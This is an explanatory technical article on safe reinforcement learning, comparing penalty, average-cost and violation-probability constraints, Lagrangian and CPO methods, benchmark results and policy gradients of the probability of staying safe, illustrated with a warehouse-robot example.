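# Reinforcement learning that optimises the probability of staying safe

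## What it means to optimise the probability of staying safe

Reinforcement learning (RL) is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called an agent, learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. Engineers use it to train controllers for robots, drones and vehicles. Because these machines can do damage, researchers in safe RL look for ways to keep the agent out of harmful situations while it does its task. Usually they subtract a penalty for accidents from the reward, or limit the average amount of unsafe behaviour. A smaller group of methods deals instead with the probability that the agent completes a whole run without a single safety violation. Some constrain that probability during training, some maximise it, and some prove a bound on it.

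*Safe and Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Yamagata and Santos-Rodríguez, 2024) identifies four meanings of "safe RL" in the literature: consistent performance, respect for stated constraints, a reward that matches what people really want, and a way for humans to intervene. Methods that optimise the probability of staying safe address the second, and they assume that someone has already correctly defined what counts as unsafe.

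### A robot, a policy and a safe set

For example, a robot might have to carry parcels across a warehouse without hitting a shelf or a person. At each time step, the robot observes the current state (its position and speed, and where the shelves and people are), picks an action such as a wheel speed, and receives a reward, such as one point per delivered parcel. A run from the starting state to the last step is called an episode.

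The standard model of this situation is the Markov decision process (MDP). It has a set of states, a set of actions, a reward function, a distribution over starting states, and transition probabilities, which give the chance of each next state for each current state and action. "Markov" means that these chances don't depend on how the robot reached its current state. Many versions add a discount factor, which makes later rewards count for less.

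The robot picks its actions according to a policy, π(a | s), which gives the probability of taking action a in state s. In current practice the policy is usually a neural network, and training adjusts the network's weights to increase the expected total reward. The training algorithm typically is not given the transition probabilities, so it has to run episodes and learn from them.

The designer defines safety by marking some states as the safe set. For the warehouse robot, these could be all states in which it touches nothing. If the robot must also obey a speed limit near people, the state has to include its speed and its distance to people, because otherwise the safe set can't express the limit.

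Chen, Subramanian and Paternain (2023), in *Probabilistic Constraint for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning*, call a policy (1 − δ)-safe if

P(s_t is in the safe set for every t = 0, 1, …, T) ≥ 1 − δ.

The left-hand side is the safety probability over steps 0 to T. The randomness comes from the starting state, the policy's choices and the transitions. The number δ is the violation limit. With δ = 0.01, the robot may leave the safe set, even briefly, in at most one episode in a hundred on average.

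The words "for every t" are inside the probability, so it measures the chance that a whole episode is safe. Brunke, Greeff and colleagues (2021), in their widely used survey *Safe Learning in Robotics*, instead write the probabilistic constraint separately for each time step, which doesn't determine how many episodes are safe throughout. Suppose a robot is safe with probability 0.99 at each of 100 steps. If the unsafe steps occur independently, only about 37% of episodes are safe throughout (0.99 to the power of 100). If they all fall in the same 1% of episodes, 99% are. If every episode has exactly one unsafe step, at a uniformly random step, no episode is safe throughout.

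### Three ways of writing safety into training

The oldest method is to subtract a penalty from the reward. The agent maximises its expected reward minus λ times its violations, where the designer chooses the penalty weight λ. *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Ray, Achiam and Amodei, 2019) gave the main objection, that no formula converts the designer's safety requirement into the right λ before training starts. If λ is too small, the agent is unsafe, and if it is too large, the agent may learn nothing useful. In practice, engineers train the agent, look at the result, change λ and train again.

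A second device, the constrained MDP (CMDP), adds a cost function to the MDP, for example a cost of 1 for every step outside the safe set. The policy must maximise reward while keeping the expected total cost below a limit d. Ray and his co-authors described the CMDP as the de facto standard. It has stayed popular because expected total cost has the same mathematical form as expected total reward, as *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) explains. If the discount factors are equal, adding λ times one to the other gives another expected sum over steps, which any ordinary RL algorithm can handle.

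The third option is to maximise expected reward subject to the inequality above, which limits the violation probability itself. Here δ has a direct meaning that people can discuss without knowing the algorithm. Chen and colleagues suggest that researchers nevertheless kept to cumulative costs because they lacked a usable expression for the gradient of the safety probability, which describes how that probability changes with the network's weights.

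### Why a cap on average cost is a different requirement

Suppose episodes last 100 steps and every step outside the safe set costs 1. Under policy A, the robot gets stuck against a shelf in one episode out of 100 and stays there for 50 steps. Under policy B, it clips something in every other episode and drives on at once.

| | Policy A | Policy B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Episodes with any unsafe step | 1% | 50% |
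| Unsafe steps in such an episode | 50 | 1 |
| Average unsafe steps per episode | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Share of all steps inside the safe set | 99.5% | 99.5% |

A penalty of λ per unsafe step lowers both policies' scores by 0.5λ, so changing λ does not change the difference between them. Both policies satisfy a CMDP limit of d = 0.5 and violate any lower limit, so no choice of d allows A and excludes B, but a limit of δ = 0.05 on the probability of a violation does.

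The right measure depends on the harm. If "unsafe" means that a motor runs hot, the damage builds up over time and the average is a sensible measure. Wagner, Kanwar and Ong (2025) make the same distinction in *SB-TRPO*, arguing that expected-cost limits suit battery use or wear but not collisions with people. They cite 25 as a typical cost limit in Safety Gymnasium, a common set of simulated test tasks. A policy that incurs a cost of 20 in every episode complies with that limit.

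Capping the expected number of unsafe steps at δ also caps the violation probability at δ, but the reverse does not hold. Wachi and colleagues show this with Boole's inequality. The event "unsafe at some step" is the union of the events "unsafe at step 1", "unsafe at step 2" and so on, so its probability is at most the sum of theirs, which is the expected number of unsafe steps. The cap on the expected number is a much stricter constraint, however. With δ = 0.01, policy A meets the probability limit exactly, yet it averages 0.5 unsafe steps, fifty times the permitted 0.01. A designer who uses the cap therefore rules out policies like A and loses any reward they would have earned.

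Relaxing the average to a requirement such as "inside the safe set for 99% of the time" does not help either. *Safe Policies for Reinforcement Learning via Primal-Dual Methods* (2019) treats such an average as necessary for (1 − δ)-safety but not sufficient. Policy B, for example, meets this requirement at 99.5% but has a collision in half its episodes.

The mismatch comes from adding up costs step by step. The probability of a violation is itself an expected value, that of a variable equal to 1 if the episode contains any unsafe step and 0 otherwise. In *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues (2026) use this fact to write both requirements as E[g] ≤ 0, where g is a function of the whole trajectory, but they note that the requirements are not equivalent. A designer can remove the mismatch by recording in the state whether a violation has already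 happened and assigning a cost only to the first. The mismatch also disappears when the limit is zero, because costs cannot be negative and an average of zero therefore rules out any violation.

Experiments also show that average cost and the probability of staying safe can rank methods differently. Wagner and colleagues compared their method, SB-TRPO, with ten older ones, reporting both the average cost and the share of episodes with no cost at all. On a task in which a simulated swimmer must respect a speed limit, SB-TRPO had an average cost of 0.87 and 98% cost-free episodes. CUP, an older CMDP method, had a lower average cost, 0.14, but only 90% cost-free episodes. Two other CMDP methods, FOCOPS and P3O, tied at 88% although their average costs were 3.0 and 0.22. The spread between training runs was wide (the 0.87 has a standard deviation of 3.24), so these figures are weak evidence about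 which method is best.

### Soft constraints, probabilistic guarantees and hard guarantees

Surveys sort the field by how much anyone can prove about the outcome, which is a separate question from what to optimise. Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues (2022) use three classes in *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*.

With soft constraints, safety is part of the training objective and the agent may try any action in any state. The policy usually becomes safer during training, but there is no formal statement of how safe it is. Penalty methods and most CMDP methods use soft constraints. Their advantage is that they need no model of the robot or its surroundings.

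Methods with probabilistic guarantees restrict the agent's states and actions using a probabilistic model, either given in advance or fitted to data. They can occasionally allow an unsafe action. Krasowski and colleagues recommend these methods when engineers cannot set firm limits on how large measurement errors and disturbances can be.

Hard guarantees require that the agent take only actions that a verification procedure has cleared. A shield, for instance, can enforce this by blocking or replacing all other actions. The procedure may reject some safe actions but must never clear an unsafe one, so it needs a model that covers everything the real system can do, including its behaviour under the worst disturbances. Even then, the guarantee covers only what the specification defines as safe. Krasowski and colleagues note that designers often weaken the specification to "legal" or "passive"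 safety, under which an unavoidable collision caused by someone else does not count as a violation.

Brunke and colleagues use a similar ranking with three levels. Constraint satisfaction is "encouraged" at the lowest level, achieved with probability p at the second, and guaranteed at the highest. They place limits on expected cost at the lowest level, alongside penalties.

Including a probability in the training objective does not by itself put a method in a higher safety category. If engineers train a network against a violation limit of 1% but have no proof that training met the limit, the limit is still a soft constraint. The network has a better target than one trained on average cost, but the evidence for the safety of either comes from running it and counting violations.

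### Safe while learning, or safe afterwards

An agent that learns by trial and error will try some bad actions, so it matters whether a safety guarantee holds during training or only for the finished policy. In their survey, Wachi and colleagues give each algorithm one letter for safety during training and another for safety after convergence. Several of the best-known CMDP algorithms, including constrained policy optimisation (CPO), get neither letter. Methods that learn from a fixed set of old data get the training letter automatically, because the agent never acts in the real environment while it learns.

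Many authors deliberately leave safety during training out of scope. Wagner and colleagues assume that training takes place in simulation, where a crash does no damage. *Synthesizing Safe Policies under Probabilistic Constraints with Reinforcement Learning* (2020) likewise presents an algorithm that ensures safety only once it has converged. Krasowski and colleagues, by contrast, exclude from their survey methods that only verify a policy after training, because a robot that learns or fine-tunes in the physical world needs protection from the first step. Fisac and Akametalu gave an early demonstration of such protection in *A General Safety Framework for Learning-Based Control in Uncertain Robotic Systems* (2017), in which a real quadrotor learned to fly by RL without ever crashing. Their controller intervened only when a safety computation required it or when new observations undermined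 confidence in that computation, which relied on approximate knowledge of how the quadrotor moves.

Mestres and colleagues prove that if the first policy in training satisfies the constraint, then with high probability every later policy does too, up to a margin for bias and sampling error in the estimates. Accidents can still happen during training, since a policy that exactly meets a 5% violation limit leaves the safe set in about 50 of every 1,000 training episodes.

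The theorem also contains two probabilities that are easy to confuse. The violation limit applies to the robot's behaviour under a given policy. The confidence level is the probability that the sampled episodes were representative enough for the bound to hold, and it falls with each update. For 99% confidence over 1,000 updates, the chance of misleading estimates at any one update must be at most 1 in 100,000.

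### What to ask of a safety claim

"Safe with probability 0.99" is therefore not yet a complete statement. Four questions fill it in:

- What does the bound cover? It may be an expected cost, a probability per step, or a probability over a whole episode, and for an episode the length matters. A robot that runs 1,000 episodes at a violation probability of 1% can expect about ten violations.
- When does it hold: from the first training step, after every update, or only for the finished policy?
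- With what confidence? A proof from a known model holds outright if the model is right. A bound computed from samples holds with a stated confidence.
- Under which assumptions? Brunke and colleagues observe that safety guarantees can only come from the assumptions and structure in the way the problem is set up.

How useful a theorem is on a real machine often depends on whether the algorithm being run meets the theorem's assumptions. Wagner and colleagues prove that an idealised version of SB-TRPO converges to zero cost wherever a zero-cost policy exists, provided the MDP is finite and each update solves its optimisation problem exactly. Their practical algorithm meets neither condition, because it uses neural networks, continuous states and gradients estimated from samples. On the hardest driving task they tried, in which a simulated car must reach a goal among hazards, 34% of its episodes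 contained a violation.

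## Tuned penalties and average-cost limits

Engineers usually tune a penalty weight by trial and error. A choice between two routes shows why the right weight is hard to guess.

### Two routes and one penalty weight

Suppose the warehouse robot can deliver a parcel by a short route, which earns 10 on average with a 5% risk of a collision, or by a long route, which earns 6 with a 1% risk. A collision ends the episode, so each episode has at most one. With a penalty weight of λ, the short route scores 10 − 0.05λ and the long route scores 6 − 0.01λ. The long route scores higher only if 0.04λ > 4, which means λ must exceed 100.

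If the short route instead earns 20, perhaps because customers pay extra for speed, λ has to exceed 14/0.04 = 350 for the long route to score higher, even though neither risk has changed. With λ = 200, the robot took the long route under the old rewards. If it is retrained with the new rewards and the same λ, it takes the short route and collides five times as often.

With a violation limit of δ = 0.02, the best policy is the same under the old and new rewards. The robot may take the short route with probability x as long as 0.05x + 0.01(1 − x) ≤ 0.02, which means x ≤ 0.25. Since the short route earns more, the best policy takes it in 25% of episodes, for an average reward of 7 under the old rewards and 9.5 under the new ones.

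No fixed λ makes this mixture the only optimal policy. Below the threshold, the robot does best by always taking the short route, and above it, by always taking the long one. At the threshold (λ = 100 with the old rewards), both routes score 5, and so does every mixture of them.

The fixed penalty weight causes the failure in this example, not the use of average cost. Each episode has at most one collision, so the expected number of collisions equals the violation probability, and a CMDP limit of d = 0.02 would select the same 25% mixture.

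### How PPO-Lagrangian adjusts the weight

Lagrangian methods let the training algorithm look for λ. The designer chooses the cost limit d, and λ goes up while the agent is over the limit and down while it is under. The most common version, PPO-Lagrangian, builds on proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard RL algorithm that makes only small changes to the policy at a time. Each round of training has four steps:

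1. The agent runs a batch of episodes with its current policy and records the reward and cost of every step.
2. Two neural networks estimate the future reward and the future cost from each state. With their help the algorithm computes two "advantages" for each action the agent took: A_R, the extra reward compared with the policy's average in that state, and A_C, the extra cost.
3. The algorithm combines them into A_R − λA_C. It makes actions with a positive total more likely and the others less likely. PPO removes the incentive to go further once an action's new probability differs from its old one by more than a set ratio.
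4. The algorithm updates the weight: λ becomes max(0, λ + η(J_C − d)), where J_C is the average cost per episode in the batch and η is a step size.

*Integrating LTL Constraints into PPO for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives steps 3 and 4 in this form, with a separate λ for each constraint. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes λ as a learned price of violating the constraint. With a limit of 25, an average cost of 45 and η = 0.01, λ rises by 0.2 in that round.

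In the two-route example with d = 0.02, we can assume for simplicity that the robot always takes the route that currently scores higher. While λ is below 100, the robot takes the short route and λ rises by 0.03η per round. Above 100, it takes the long route and λ falls by 0.01η per round. So λ hovers around 100, with about three rounds on the long route for every round on the short one. Averaged over these rounds, the robot takes the short route 25% of the time, which is the correct mixture. If the short route earns 20, λ automatically climbs to about 350.

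However, the policy in any single round uses only one route, so an engineer who keeps the last policy gets a collision risk of either 1% or 5%, depending on when training stopped.

Neural-network policies change more gradually than this, but they show the same back-and-forth. *SGPC* (Liu, Zhang and Cong, 2026) attributes it to the fall in λ after the policy meets the limit, when reward dominates the update and can push the policy back over. The step size η also matters a great deal. *Constrained Variational Policy Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Cen and colleagues, 2022) points out that the ideal λ for a fixed policy is infinite if the policy is over the limit and zero if it is under. Each update can only move λ some distance towards one of these values, and η determines how far.

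Engineers therefore still have to choose settings. *RECREG* (2026) uses a starting λ of 10 or 100, a step size of 0.01 and a maximum λ of 100 for its PPO-Lagrangian runs. Those values suit its tasks but would fail in the route example. Starting from 10, λ would grow by only 0.0003 per round and take 300,000 rounds to reach 100. With the higher reward, λ could never reach 350 because its maximum is 100.

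Researchers have tried to damp the oscillation with better update rules for λ. PID Lagrangian methods, for instance, use a rule from control engineering that also responds to how quickly the cost is changing. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) uses a more elaborate controller that estimates disturbances and compensates for them. It treats the classic and PID rules as special cases.

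*CSPO* (Belouadah, Kubler and Le Traon, 2026) keeps the rule for λ and adds a second penalty that applies only while the policy is over the limit. This penalty is proportional to the excess cost divided by the squared length of the cost gradient, so it is larger where cost responds weakly to changes in the policy and smaller where a large step would overshoot. A coefficient α sets its overall strength, and with α = 0 the method reduces to PPO-Lagrangian. The main experiments use α = 0.85 for locomotion and 0.3 for navigation, so this method too was run with a value chosen for each family of tasks, although the paper also proposes a rule for adapting α automatically.

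### How CPO limits each update

Constrained policy optimisation (CPO), which Joshua Achiam and colleagues introduced in 2017, puts the cost limit inside every policy update. It relies on an exact identity for the expected discounted cost J_C of a new policy π′ compared with the current policy π:

J_C(π′) = J_C(π) + E[A_C(s, a)] / (1 − γ).

Here γ is the discount factor, A_C is the cost advantage under π, and the expectation is over the states and actions that occur under π′. The agent hasn't run π′ yet, so the algorithm uses the states the agent visited under π instead. This approximation is good only if the two policies behave similarly.

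For that reason CPO restricts the search to a "trust region", a set of policies with a small Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the current one. KL divergence measures how much two probability distributions differ. Within the trust region, CPO replaces the reward and the cost with straight-line approximations and computes the change in the network's weights that is predicted to give the most reward while keeping the predicted cost at or below d. It then tests this change on the batch and, if the change breaks a limit, tries shorter and shorter steps in the same direction.

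Unlike PPO-Lagrangian, CPO doesn't need a penalty to build up over many rounds, but it requires more computation and relies on the approximations. Halving the step cuts the error of a straight-line approximation to about a quarter but never eliminates it. The advantages are also estimated from a finite batch. As Belouadah and colleagues write, CPO's theoretical guarantees hold under idealised assumptions.

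### How far these methods miss their limits

The largest recent comparison gives a fairly favourable picture of PPO-Lagrangian. Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues (2026), in *CRAX*, trained seven safe RL methods on eight simulated robot tasks at three levels of difficulty, with ten training runs each and a cost limit of 25. One of the seven, PPOCost, was ordinary PPO with the costs subtracted from the reward. This table gives the share of tasks on which each method's final policy stayed within the limit:

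| Method | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PPO, ignoring cost | 25% | 12% | 0% |
| PPOCost (fixed penalty) | 88% | 38% | 25% |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 88% | 100% | 100% |
| PPO with PID updates of λ | 100% | 50% | 88% |

The fixed penalty worked on seven of the eight easiest tasks and only two of the hardest, as expected if the right λ changes with the task. PPO-Lagrangian stayed within the limit almost everywhere but earned little reward, and on levels 2 and 3 it was never the best of the safe methods. Its safety was less sensitive to tuning than its critics suggest. In the paper's sweeps, its cost stayed close to the limit under most settings, while its reward depended strongly on general PPO settings unrelated to safety.

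Other benchmarks from 2026 are less encouraging. Belouadah and colleagues measured the average cost over the last 100 rounds of training on nine Safety Gymnasium tasks, again with a limit of 25. PPO-Lagrangian exceeded the limit on four tasks, three of them by small amounts (25.5, 25.8 and 26.8) and the swimmer task by more (30.5). CPO reached 33.3 on a task in which a simulated car has to press buttons and 28.1 on the one-legged Hopper, but stayed below the limit on Ant, at 19.6.

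These averages do not show that the cost moves back and forth across the limit during training. *SteinGate* (2026) reports that PPO-Lagrangian stayed above its limit for sustained periods during training and that CPO stayed close to or above its limit. Even CSPO, which Belouadah and colleagues designed for fast recovery, typically needed two to eight rounds, each a whole batch of episodes, to get back under the limit on the three locomotion tasks for which they give recovery times.

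Larger failures occurred in Liu, Zhang and Cong's tests of SAC-Lag and TD3-Lag, which apply the Lagrangian method to two RL algorithms that reuse old data. They trained five agents per method and ran each for 100 episodes afterwards. They also repeated some tasks with stricter limits. These are the average costs on Hopper, with their own method, SAC-SGPC, for comparison:

| Cost limit | SAC-Lag | TD3-Lag | SAC-SGPC |
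| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 25 | 17.1 | 72.9 | 4.0 |
| 15 | 22.6 | 7.3 | 3.3 |
| 5 | 32.7 | 390.2 | 0.0 |

A stricter limit did not reliably produce a safer agent. SAC-Lag's cost rose as the limit fell, and TD3-Lag's cost went from half the limit to 78 times the limit when the limit dropped from 15 to 5. But on a navigation task called PointGoal, TD3-Lag's costs stayed close to the limits, at 24.1, 15.8 and 4.1.

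The spread in these results suggests that some training runs fail completely while others succeed. SAC-Lag's average cost on the HalfCheetah task was 195, with a standard deviation of 389. If one agent in five exceeded the speed limit at almost every one of an episode's 1,000 steps and the other four never did, the results would have almost exactly this mean and standard deviation. An engineer who trains a single agent cannot know in advance whether it will succeed or fail. Yao, Liu and colleagues (2023) observe in *Constraint-Conditioned Policy Optimization for Versatile Safe Reinforcement Learning* that most constrained methods train for one fixed limit, so even an engineer with a well-behaved agent needs another training run for each new limit.

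The worst results for a whole group of methods come from a simulated racing task in *Vision–Language Signals in Constrained RL* (2026). On the task's middle level, where the cost limit was 25, average costs ranged from 45.1 for FOCOPS to 133.0 for P3O, and every training run exceeded the limit. CPO and PPO-Lagrangian also exceeded their limits on this benchmark.

Part of the contrast with CRAX may come from the amount of training. The racing agents trained for one million steps, and no method completed a stage of the route, while the CRAX agents trained for 500 million. Liu, Zhang and Cong trained their agents for one to three million steps and also warn that CPO might need more. The number of runs also matters. Tomilin and colleagues found that the typical 95% confidence interval was ±40% of the average with three runs, as in the racing experiment, and ±22% with five.

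### What an average limit leaves open

All these benchmarks measure average cost, so even a method that meets its limit may violate safety in most episodes.

*Revisiting Safe Exploration in Safe Reinforcement learning* (Eckel, Zhang and Bödecker, 2024) also criticises average limits, but it treats long violations as more harmful. Its measure takes the longest unbroken series of unsafe steps in each batch of episodes, as a share of the episode's length, and averages this over batches. With ten episodes per batch, policy A, which gets stuck for 50 of 100 steps in 1% of episodes, scores about 0.048, and policy B, which clips something for one step in half of its episodes, scores about 0.010. A therefore counts as more dangerous, whereas a limit on the violation probability would rank B as worse. The paper's measure would be hard to defend for collisions with people.

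The Lagrangian method can also constrain a probability if the designer changes the cost. *A Universal Policy Wrapper With Guarantees* (2026) runs PPO-Lagrangian with a single yes-or-no cost per episode, based on whether the final state lies in a goal set, and updates λ from the average of this cost over finished episodes. That average estimates the probability of failing the task. If any episode with a violation had a cost of 1 and every other episode a cost of 0, the average would estimate the violation probability instead. The oscillation would remain, and an agent that gets one number at the end of an episode learns little about which action caused the problem.

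Safe RLHF, published by Josef Dai and colleagues in 2023, applies an average-cost limit to language-model training. It is a variant of reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model using people's comparisons of its answers. One model, fitted to judgements of helpfulness, supplies the reward, and another, fitted to judgements of harmfulness, supplies the cost. The method adjusts λ during training to keep the average cost below a limit. Harmful answers have positive costs and harmless answers have negative ones, so very harmless answers can offset harmful ones in the average. The limit therefore doesn't fix the share of answers that are harmful.

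### When a large penalty is provably enough

Designers generally can't work out the right λ in advance, but they can if they want no violations at all and a policy with no violations exists. A penalty larger than the most the agent could gain from a violation is then sufficient, and a formula can give its size.

Miller, Zeitler and colleagues (2023), in *Searching for Optimal Runtime Assurance via Reachability and Reinforcement Learning*, prove such a result for runtime assurance systems. These systems switch a vehicle between an experimental controller and a trusted backup, and the designers usually want to use the experimental one as much as safety allows. The theorem assumes a finite number of states n, deterministic transitions, and rewards between 0 and r_max. The designer replaces the reward in every unsafe state with

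−r_max / (γⁿ(1 − γ)).

A safe policy exists if and only if the best achievable total under the new rewards is at least zero. In that case, any optimal policy that chooses its action from the current state alone is safe and at least as good as every other safe policy.

The proof relies on the fact that such a policy produces a single run in a deterministic system. If that run reaches an unsafe state, it does so in fewer than n steps, because after that it only repeats itself. The discounted penalty is therefore more than γⁿ times the original penalty. This is larger than r_max/(1 − γ), the most that any run can earn, so an unsafe run always has a negative total. The total for a safe run is never negative, because none of its rewards are.

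The penalty grows quickly with the number of states. For r_max = 1 and γ = 0.99, it is about 270 with 100 states and 2.3 million with 1,000. With random transitions, the formula also divides by the smallest probability of any path of length n, which can make the penalty extremely large.

In their experiments, Miller and colleagues replaced n with the number of steps in an episode. With 400-step episodes and γ = 0.995, the penalty is roughly 1,500 times the reward for one step. They trained with PPO, which may not find the optimal policy that the theorem requires, so they tested the network after every training iteration and chose the best-performing version among those that had been safe. The chosen policies caused no violations in any test scenario, including those with starting conditions absent from training. In two scenarios, a competing method made more use of the experimental controller,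 so the trained policies were not optimal there.

Honari, Ghafarian Tamizi and Najjaran (2024), in *Safety Optimized Reinforcement Learning via Multi-Objective Policy Optimization*, need a much smaller penalty because they make a different assumption. They call a state irrecoverable if it is not yet unsafe but every sequence of actions from it leads to a violation, like that of a robot moving too fast to stop before a shelf. They assume that the violation then follows within H steps, where H is known. If the agent receives −C at every step from the violation onwards, the penalty must satisfy

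C > (r_max − r_min)/γᴴ − r_max.

This ranks every run that stays safe forever above every run that ends in a violation. With rewards between −1 and 1, γ = 0.99 and H = 10, any C above 1.21 is enough.

Their method, Safety Optimized RL (SORL), also changes the reward before any violation occurs. A safety critic Q, a learned estimate of the discounted probability of future failure, reduces a positive reward r to (1 − wQ)r and turns a negative one into wQr, where w is a positive weight. Since this changes what safe runs earn as well, the guarantee needs a new condition:

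w·γ_s·r_min/(1 − γ) > R.

The left side is a lower bound on the total from a run that stays safe for ever, where γ_s is the safety critic's own discount factor. R is an upper bound on the total from a run that ends in a violation, calculated for whichever number of steps before the violation gives the highest value. When the condition holds, every safe action has a higher optimal value than every unsafe one in the same state.

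The proof requires rewards with known bounds on both sides of zero, and each state must be either definitely safe or definitely unsafe. It also assumes that after a safe action the agent can avoid violations for ever. In practice, the algorithm estimates the reward bounds from the data so far, and the designer chooses the size of the gap between the two sides of the condition. A gap close to zero favours performance over safety. Honari and colleagues report considerably fewer violations than six other methods in seven simulated robot tasks, but choosing the gap brings back some of the tuning the formula was supposed to remove.

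Neither theorem helps with the warehouse robot. Both of its routes carry some risk, so no policy is safe by Miller and colleagues' definition and no action is safe by SORL's. With a very large penalty, the robot would always take the long route and earn an average reward of 6, although a designer who accepts a 2% risk could get 7.

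## Policy gradients for the probability of staying safe

The two-route robot needs a training method that can directly target a 2% violation probability. Chen and colleagues formulate the problem in terms of this probability. Their algorithm searches for the network weights θ that maximise the expected total reward while keeping the safety probability at or above 1 − δ.

The Lagrangian method works for any constraint whose gradient the algorithm can estimate from episodes. Textbooks give the gradient of an expected sum of costs. In *Policy Gradients for Probabilistic Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Chen, Subramanian and Paternain derived what they believe is the first explicit gradient of the safety probability.

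### From an indicator to a gradient

Let G equal 1 if every state in an episode is safe and 0 otherwise. The safety probability is the expected value of G. If there are finitely many possible episodes τ, this is the sum of p(τ)G(τ) over all of them, where p(τ) is the probability of episode τ under the current policy. Only p(τ) depends on θ. The likelihood-ratio identity, ∇p = p ∇log p, turns the gradient of the sum back into an expected value:

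∇P(safe) = Σ G(τ) ∇p(τ) = E[G ∇log p(τ)].

The probability of an episode is a product. It multiplies the probability of the starting state, the policy's probability π(a_t | s_t) for each action, and the transition probability for each next state. The logarithm turns this product into a sum. The gradient of every term except the policy's is zero, because θ does not affect where the robot starts or how the warehouse responds to an action. This leaves

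∇P(safe) = E[G × (∇log π(a_0 | s_0) + … + ∇log π(a_{T−1} | s_{T−1}))].

The last action, a_T, drops out because no state after it counts. The agent can therefore estimate the gradient from its own episodes, without the transition probabilities. Chen and colleagues derive the formula by recursion over time steps, while Mestres and colleagues apply the identity to any bounded function of the whole trajectory, including G.

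Each term ∇log π(a | s) points in the direction that makes action a more likely in state s. The gradient of the probability of staying safe multiplies every term by the same G, because one early collision makes the whole episode unsafe, however carefully the robot drives afterwards. In the gradient of the expected reward, each term is instead multiplied by only the sum of the rewards that come after the action.

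### Estimating the gradient from single episodes

The simplest way to estimate the gradient is to run one episode and calculate the expression inside the expected value. Chen and colleagues call this SPG-REINFORCE, after "safe policy gradient" and a classic RL algorithm. The estimate is correct on average, but G is 0 in every unsafe episode, which makes the estimate zero too, so the agent learns about safety only from safe episodes.

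The two-route robot shows how noisy SPG-REINFORCE estimates are. Suppose a single weight θ controls the choice of route and the robot currently takes each route half the time. The safety probability is then 97% and its true gradient is −0.01, so raising θ, which means more short trips, makes the robot slightly less safe. SPG-REINFORCE gives +0.5 after a safe short trip, −0.5 after a safe long trip and 0 after a collision. These values average −0.01, but the standard error only falls to the size of the gradient after about 2,400 episodes.

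Subtracting a constant "baseline" from G can remove much of this noise without changing the gradient estimate's expected value, because the terms ∇log π average to zero over the policy's own actions. Mestres and colleagues include baselines in their version of the formula, but the two SPG estimators have none. With a baseline of 1, safe trips contribute nothing to the estimate, and each collision lowers the probability of the route that led to it. For the two-route robot, this cuts the number of episodes needed from 2,400 to about 75.

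A baseline doesn't help if almost every episode is unsafe. An untrained robot that is safe with probability 0.9 at each of 100 independent steps completes a safe episode about once in 38,000 attempts. Even the exact gradient is then nearly zero, because it equals the safety probability times the episode's sum of ∇log π, averaged over safe episodes.

### Replacing the future with a safety critic

The second estimator, SPG-Actor-Critic, splits G at each step t into two factors. One is 1 if the robot has been safe up to step t, and the other is 1 if it stays safe from step t + 1 to the end. Once the robot has chosen action a_t in state s_t, the first factor is already known. The algorithm can replace the second by its expected value, which is the probability of staying safe for the rest of the episode. A safety critic estimates this probability, and the gradient becomes

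E[Σ_t (safe up to t) × P(safe from t + 1 to T | s_t, a_t) × ∇log π(a_t | s_t)].

If the robot hits a shelf at step 60, SPG-REINFORCE learns nothing from the episode, but SPG-Actor-Critic still learns from the 60 actions before the collision.

The critic also reduces the noise. Two episodes get the same weight at step t if the robot was in the same position and took the same action, even if one ended well and the other badly. Replacing a random quantity by its conditional expected value never increases its variance. Chen and colleagues prove that this lowers the variance of the summed weights, but they leave out the factor ∇log π, so they call the claim about the full estimator an intuition. The argument also holds for each step's term with that factor included, but terms from different steps are correlated, and the proof does not cover their sum.

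In the two-route example, a perfect critic on its own hardly helps:

| Estimator | Episodes until the standard error equals the gradient |
| --- | --- |
| SPG-REINFORCE | about 2,400 |
| SPG-REINFORCE with a baseline of 1 | about 75 |
| SPG-Actor-Critic with a perfect critic | about 2,350 |
| The same with a baseline of 0.97 | 1 |

Without a baseline, most of the noise comes from which route the robot took, and the critic does not remove that noise. In the last row, every episode gives exactly −0.01. A real critic has to learn its probabilities from the same episodes, and if those probabilities are wrong, the average of the estimates is wrong too.

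### The loop that adjusts λ

Both estimators fit into the same training loop, which Chen and colleagues call Safe Primal-Dual:

1. The agent runs an episode with its current policy.
2. The algorithm estimates the gradient of the expected reward and adds λ times the estimated gradient of the safety probability.
3. It moves θ a small step in the resulting direction.
4. It changes λ to max(0, λ − η(G − (1 − δ))), where η is a step size.

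With δ = 0.05, λ falls by 0.05η after a safe episode and rises by 0.95η after an unsafe one, so it stays level on average if one episode in twenty is unsafe. PPO-Lagrangian updates λ in a similar way, but in response to the average cost, so the designer must choose a cost function and a limit. In Safe Primal-Dual, the only safety settings are the safe set and δ, although the step sizes still need tuning.

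### Counting unsafe steps instead

An engineer who wants to avoid the sparse signal can fall back on the stricter rule from earlier, a cap of δ on the expected number of unsafe steps. To prove that it also caps the violation probability, let U_t be 1 if the state at step t is unsafe and 0 otherwise. If the episode is safe throughout, 1 − G and the sum U_0 + … + U_T are both 0. If it isn't, 1 − G is 1 and the sum is at least 1. So in every episode

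1 − G ≤ U_0 + U_1 + … + U_T,

and taking expected values on both sides gives

P(any violation) ≤ E[number of unsafe steps].

By the union bound (Boole's inequality), the left-hand side is at most δ whenever the right-hand side is. The right-hand side is a sum over steps, so any CMDP algorithm can constrain it.

However, the rule also rejects policies that are safe enough, as policy A showed. A's violation probability is only 1%, below the limit of δ = 5%, but it averages 0.5 unsafe steps and the rule permits only 0.05. To pass, the robot could get stuck in only one episode in 1,000, although the designer would accept a violation in one in 20.

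The rule becomes exact if the designer counts only the first violation in each episode. *Learning-Based Stochastic Optimal Control with Infinite-Horizon Probabilistic Constraints* (Cordiano, He and De Schutter, 2026) does this by adding two yes-or-no entries to the state. One records whether the trajectory has been safe so far, and the other is 1 only at the first unsafe step. An episode cannot have its first violation at both step 3 and step 7, so the probabilities of a first violation at each step add up exactly, and the inequality becomes an equality.

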